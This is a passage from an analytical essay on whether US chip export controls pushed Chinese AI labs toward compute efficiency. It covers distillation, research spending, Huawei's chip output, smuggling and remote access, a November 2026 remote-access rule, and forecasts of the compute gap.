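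Copying a technique is quicker than inventing one. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. But rich labs can copy too, especially from Chinese competitors that publish their methods. Even a lab that understands a new technique immediately may need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders make further progress in that time.

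Distillation helps the poorer lab most, because the richer one has the stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the smaller model scored 92.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, where it scored 49.1 percent against R1's 71.5. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save several times the compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. It also expects labs to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

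A severalfold saving is as large as most of the advantages in the table, so distillation alone could explain what remains of them after allowing for shared progress. It can't explain the engineering in DeepSeek's papers, since a chatbot's answers don't reveal how to schedule traffic between chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that nearly all labs distill, often from their own models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. That share is good evidence that Chinese researchers can invent things, but it doesn't measure how much their models depend on American ones.

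### How much compute invention needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 during pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computation the experiments in the original paper required and how powerful the hardware was. Researchers could have developed about half of them on no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

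His method leaves out failed experiments, which never reach published papers, and often the later tests of whether an idea works in a large model. It also omits post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, and anything closed labs keep secret. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year. If hardware requirements continue on trend, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

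Company accounts show costs that Barnett could not see. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the IPO filings of two Chinese labs, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax. Final training runs took about 12 percent of Z.ai's spending on research compute and 23 percent of MiniMax's, compared with 10 percent of OpenAI's. The rest of Z.ai's spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are uncertain estimates for three companies, and experiments often leave chips idle, so their share of actual computation may be smaller than their share of spending.

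The two findings are compatible. A successful idea may need only eight chips, but nobody knows beforehand which idea will succeed or whether it will still work at full scale. A lab that follows the leaders should skip some of this searching. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share does not.

### Scarce chips or scarce money

Chinese labs are also short of money, which would encourage thrift with or without export controls. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion for American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to both compute and capital was among the reasons for China's focus on efficiency. The published version of his testimony, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI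 over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The compute shortage is worst for the startups. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax spent in roughly comparable years. Those ratios are far larger than the 8-fold national gap in total compute, so chip supply can't fully explain them. Shortages of chips and money also worsen each other, since investors have less reason to fund a lab that can't buy the chips it needs. DeepSeek, which long relied on its parent's money, began looking for outside investors only in May 2026.

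Labs outside China help to separate the two causes. Mistral's only constraint on buying chips is money. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, which is also not a reasoning model, scored 136.5, and the difference is within the margin of error. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 in January, but it is a less fair comparison because it is a reasoning model. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Medium 3, so the scores cannot show which lab was more efficient.

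Olmo 3, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as much training text, according to Epoch AI. Distillation also contributed to this reduction, but a small lab still achieved large efficiency gains without facing export controls.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. It finds that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted toward more efficient ways of adapting, compressing and running models, including on small devices. Around major US policy announcements, programmers also copied language-model code on GitHub more often to work on it themselves. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American project, and the gap was widest around chip restrictions.

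This is direct evidence that research priorities changed when the scarcity argument implies they should have, but Jin and colleagues report an association and do not claim to have proved its cause. Another possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the first controls. Interest in language models surged everywhere, and Chinese developers had a particular reason to adapt open ones because OpenAI did not offer its service in China. The research topics that gained ground also have more to do with using models cheaply than with training the best ones. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare China with countries whose labs are just as short of money but free to buy any chip.

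## What the argument implies for export controls

People who disagree about whether the controls have failed often have different goals in mind. The most ambitious goal is to stop China from building advanced AI at all. More modest goals are to delay China's progress, limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy advanced AI, and keep American labs ahead.

The efficiency argument is strongest against the first goal. As V3 showed, the 2022 rules didn't stop China from producing a strong model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why this was always likely. A country short of chips can reserve enough for one important training run by going without elsewhere, just as a company with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make many copies or try out many new designs.

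Deployment is harder to protect in this way. According to Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for it. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve everyone. Efficiency helps here too, because a smaller cache lets the same chip serve more people. But American companies can also adopt one, so the saving doesn't necessarily reduce their lead.

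### Fewer chips, fewer experiments

A shortage of chips also limits experiments, as RAND pointed out in its February 2025 commentary. If less compute produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field rather than companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

This refutes the idea that scarcity is better than plenty, but not the weaker claim that scarcity changes what labs work on. Heim and Huang suggest that learning to use fewer chips may require having many to begin with. DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and, reportedly, 50,000 newer Nvidia chips to develop its methods on by trial and error. Lennart Heim coauthored both pieces, so neither independently confirms the other.

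Liang Wenfeng once estimated that DeepSeek needed four times as much compute as the leading labs for the same results. CSIS attributes the gap to the H800 chip, but Heim and Huang quote Liang as blaming half of it on less efficient use of data, which has nothing to do with the links between chips. The estimate suggests that scarcity had not yet put Chinese labs ahead in efficiency, but it doesn't refute the scarcity argument, because they might have been even less efficient without the shortage.

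At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI and others were putting enormous compute into next-generation research, while Chinese labs were using most of theirs to meet daily demand (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent (The Decoder, *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*).

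Lin also said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs. That is more than the roughly eightfold gap in total compute between the two countries, but consistent with the much wider gap in research spending between OpenAI and the Chinese startups. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap in capability might be widening, because American companies keep many of their models unreleased.

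Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. His account of the research supports both the scarcity argument and RAND's objection. He said Chinese labs were experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible", but were unwilling to take the risks that would let them define the next paradigm.

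### How long the controls take to work

RAND also argues that the controls need time. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek bought most of the chips behind its early models while the sales were still legal. Heim and Huang wrote shortly after R1's release that the real test would come when Chinese data centers needed upgrading or expanding.

By early 2026, part of this prediction had come true. The gap in total compute had grown from about threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, that change should lengthen the capability lag by almost five months. The lag has not clearly grown, but Epoch AI's measurements of it vary so widely that a five-month change would be hard to detect. The argument that the controls' effects are delayed was reasonable in early 2025, but it becomes less convincing with each year that the lag does not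 grow.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens as AI becomes cheaper to train. Their model is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a lab invests in training compute. The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into the model's performance, p. Better hardware improves f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

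These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more labs can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, even for the richest labs.

Suppose an American lab has 800 units of compute, a Chinese lab has 100, and methods improve threefold a year for both. Without any new chips, the Chinese lab will match the American lab's starting point in just under two years. By then the American lab will have 6,400 units of effective compute, still eight times as much. A cheap Chinese model can therefore equal an older American one even if the American lead hasn't changed.

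This reasoning assumes that both labs can use the new methods, which probably understates the American advantage, because DeepSeek publishes its techniques while American labs keep many of theirs secret. CSIS reports that American companies were already applying DeepSeek's innovations in early 2025.

It also assumes that better performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer lab gains almost nothing by improving them. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If many commercial or military uses have such a ceiling, Chinese labs could catch up in those uses while staying behind on harder problems.

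Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, adds that the chips kept from China went to other buyers. Since 2022, Nvidia has had customers for every chip that its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could make. Oracle's cofounder, Larry Ellison, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more chips.

Suppose 80 of every 100 chips go to American labs and 20 to Chinese ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. If export controls redirect 10 chips from Chinese labs to American ones, the ratio rises to 9 to 1. But it would rise to 8 to 1 even if nobody received those 10 chips. Reallocation benefits American labs, but most of the change in the ratio comes from China's loss. The benefit also depends on a worldwide shortage, because without one American labs can already buy all the chips they want.

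### Plentiful chips later, and open models now

Proponents of the scarcity argument can reply, as Brookings warns, that the shortage may be temporary and China could end up with both plentiful chips and efficient methods. By the time chips are plentiful, the published methods will give Chinese labs no special advantage, since everyone will have them. But engineers who have spent years working within tight limits may keep skills that papers don't convey. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

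Proponents can also argue that a chip shortage in China doesn't prevent people in other countries from using Chinese models. Many Chinese labs release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company in Brazil that downloads Qwen, for example, runs it on its own chips.

Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Outside developers also improve these models, and in every size class, the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests. Chinese models are almost absent from American patents, but that may only be because companies are cautious about naming them in legal documents.

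Open models are the best evidence that China can gain influence abroad without enough chips to serve foreign users itself. However, a lab may earn little from copies that other companies run. It's also unclear how much the controls contributed to the release of open models, because China's government was promoting open source before the controls began.

### Nvidia's claim about Chinese chips

Nvidia objects to the controls for a different reason. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Huang argues that tighter rules would speed up China's progress toward self-reliance, and that the United States would lose a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. This argument is about chip production, so it could be true even if Chinese labs had made no algorithmic improvements.

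Huawei is the main test of the argument. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think the company is unlikely to catch up because export controls limit the ways it can expand.

Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from outside China. RAND estimates that TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Together, these dies gave China roughly as much computing power as a million H100s. CSIS puts the number of dies at more than 2 million.

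Huawei's domestic manufacturer, SMIC, has had trouble replacing that supply. In early 2025 only about a fifth of its AI dies worked perfectly, and CSIS reports that SMIC's main obstacle to expansion was a shortage of American tools for tasks such as etching and inspection. Chip controls may encourage Chinese production by giving Huawei more customers, but equipment controls make that production harder.

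DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's Ascend chips has been mixed. In early 2025 the company reportedly found them unattractive for training. It judged that the Ascend 910C had about 60 percent of the H100's performance when running finished models, and that Huawei's software was years from being a viable alternative. The later tests of V4's software on Ascend don't show that DeepSeek can train a leading model on Huawei's hardware.

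Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 also weakens Nvidia's argument, because it means American permission to sell is not enough to keep China dependent.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in looser rules, since it earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. American AI labs have the opposite interest, because the controls handicap their competitors and leave more chips for them. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that the United States can reasonably slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from sources without a stake in the rules.

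### How loosely the controls bound

Before late 2026, smuggling was one of two major ways Chinese labs could get around the controls. CSIS recounts that in mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees to enforce these rules and many others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still finds that weak enforcement methods and a lack of resources undermine the chip controls.

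Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026. Servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests many contained AI chips. However, the same trade category includes ordinary servers. The researchers' firm, SemiAnalysis, also sells data on this market.

The other way was remote access, which was generally legal. China rented computing power abroad equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and was on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), a newsletter article drawing on reporting by The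 Information.

These leaks weaken the claim that the controls failed, because a rule that labs can easily avoid shows little about what an enforced rule would do. Critics of the controls can fairly reply that a policy nobody can enforce is also a failure. The leaks also weaken the claim that scarcity caused efficiency, since labs with rented and smuggled chips were less short of compute than the rules suggest. But those chips may still have cost more or been less dependable than legally purchased ones. Hicks's theory of induced innovation requires only a higher price, so leaky controls could still have encouraged labs to use compute somewhat more efficiently.

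### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Washington closed much of the legal route. The new rule's purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

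- An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million on the bureau's scale of processing performance, counting linked data centers together. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them, or a little over a third of the computing power of DeepSeek's V3 cluster.
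- Data centers already providing that much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.
- Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One source partly blamed American labs' increasingly effective defenses against distillation and said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expected to need a year or more if it lost all overseas compute.

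Moonshot has also scrapped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. He adds that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the capability lag could grow to nine months, up from three to six, if American labs shut off distillation completely.

These accounts fit the critics' prediction that tighter controls would slow Chinese labs, but it's too early to say they confirm it. The Reuters sources are unnamed, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access. Existing data centers have until February to get licenses, so the rule probably didn't cause Z.ai to miss its November date. American labs began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, which will make it hard to tell how much of any later slowdown is due to chips.

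Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on November 23, also gives the scarcity argument some support. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai said a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. A shortage should encourage this kind of saving, though Z.ai must have started work on it before the new rule took effect.

There are early signs of the reallocation that Allen described. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers had begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. A larger supply for non-Chinese customers would lower prices, though they could have fallen for other reasons.

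### How far the compute gap could widen

Rhodium's December 2026 scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In the first, Washington takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese remote access through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell the H200. The second approach would widen the 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold.

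| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Robust enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, doubling the compute gap would eventually add a little over three months to the capability lag. To offset that, Chinese labs would have to double their efficiency relative to American ones.

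Whether a three-month lead justifies the drawbacks of export controls depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think a lead of months could become decisive once AI can do this by itself. Huang expects more ordinary development, in which a short lead would matter less.

In the 2030 figures, the benefit of enforcement depends on whether Nvidia's claim is right. If enforcement doesn't affect how fast China's chip industry grows, it leaves the United States with a larger advantage: 17-fold instead of 5-fold if the industry grows slowly, or 5-fold instead of 3-fold if it grows fast. But if enforcement turns slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5-fold under either policy, and enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead only in the years before.
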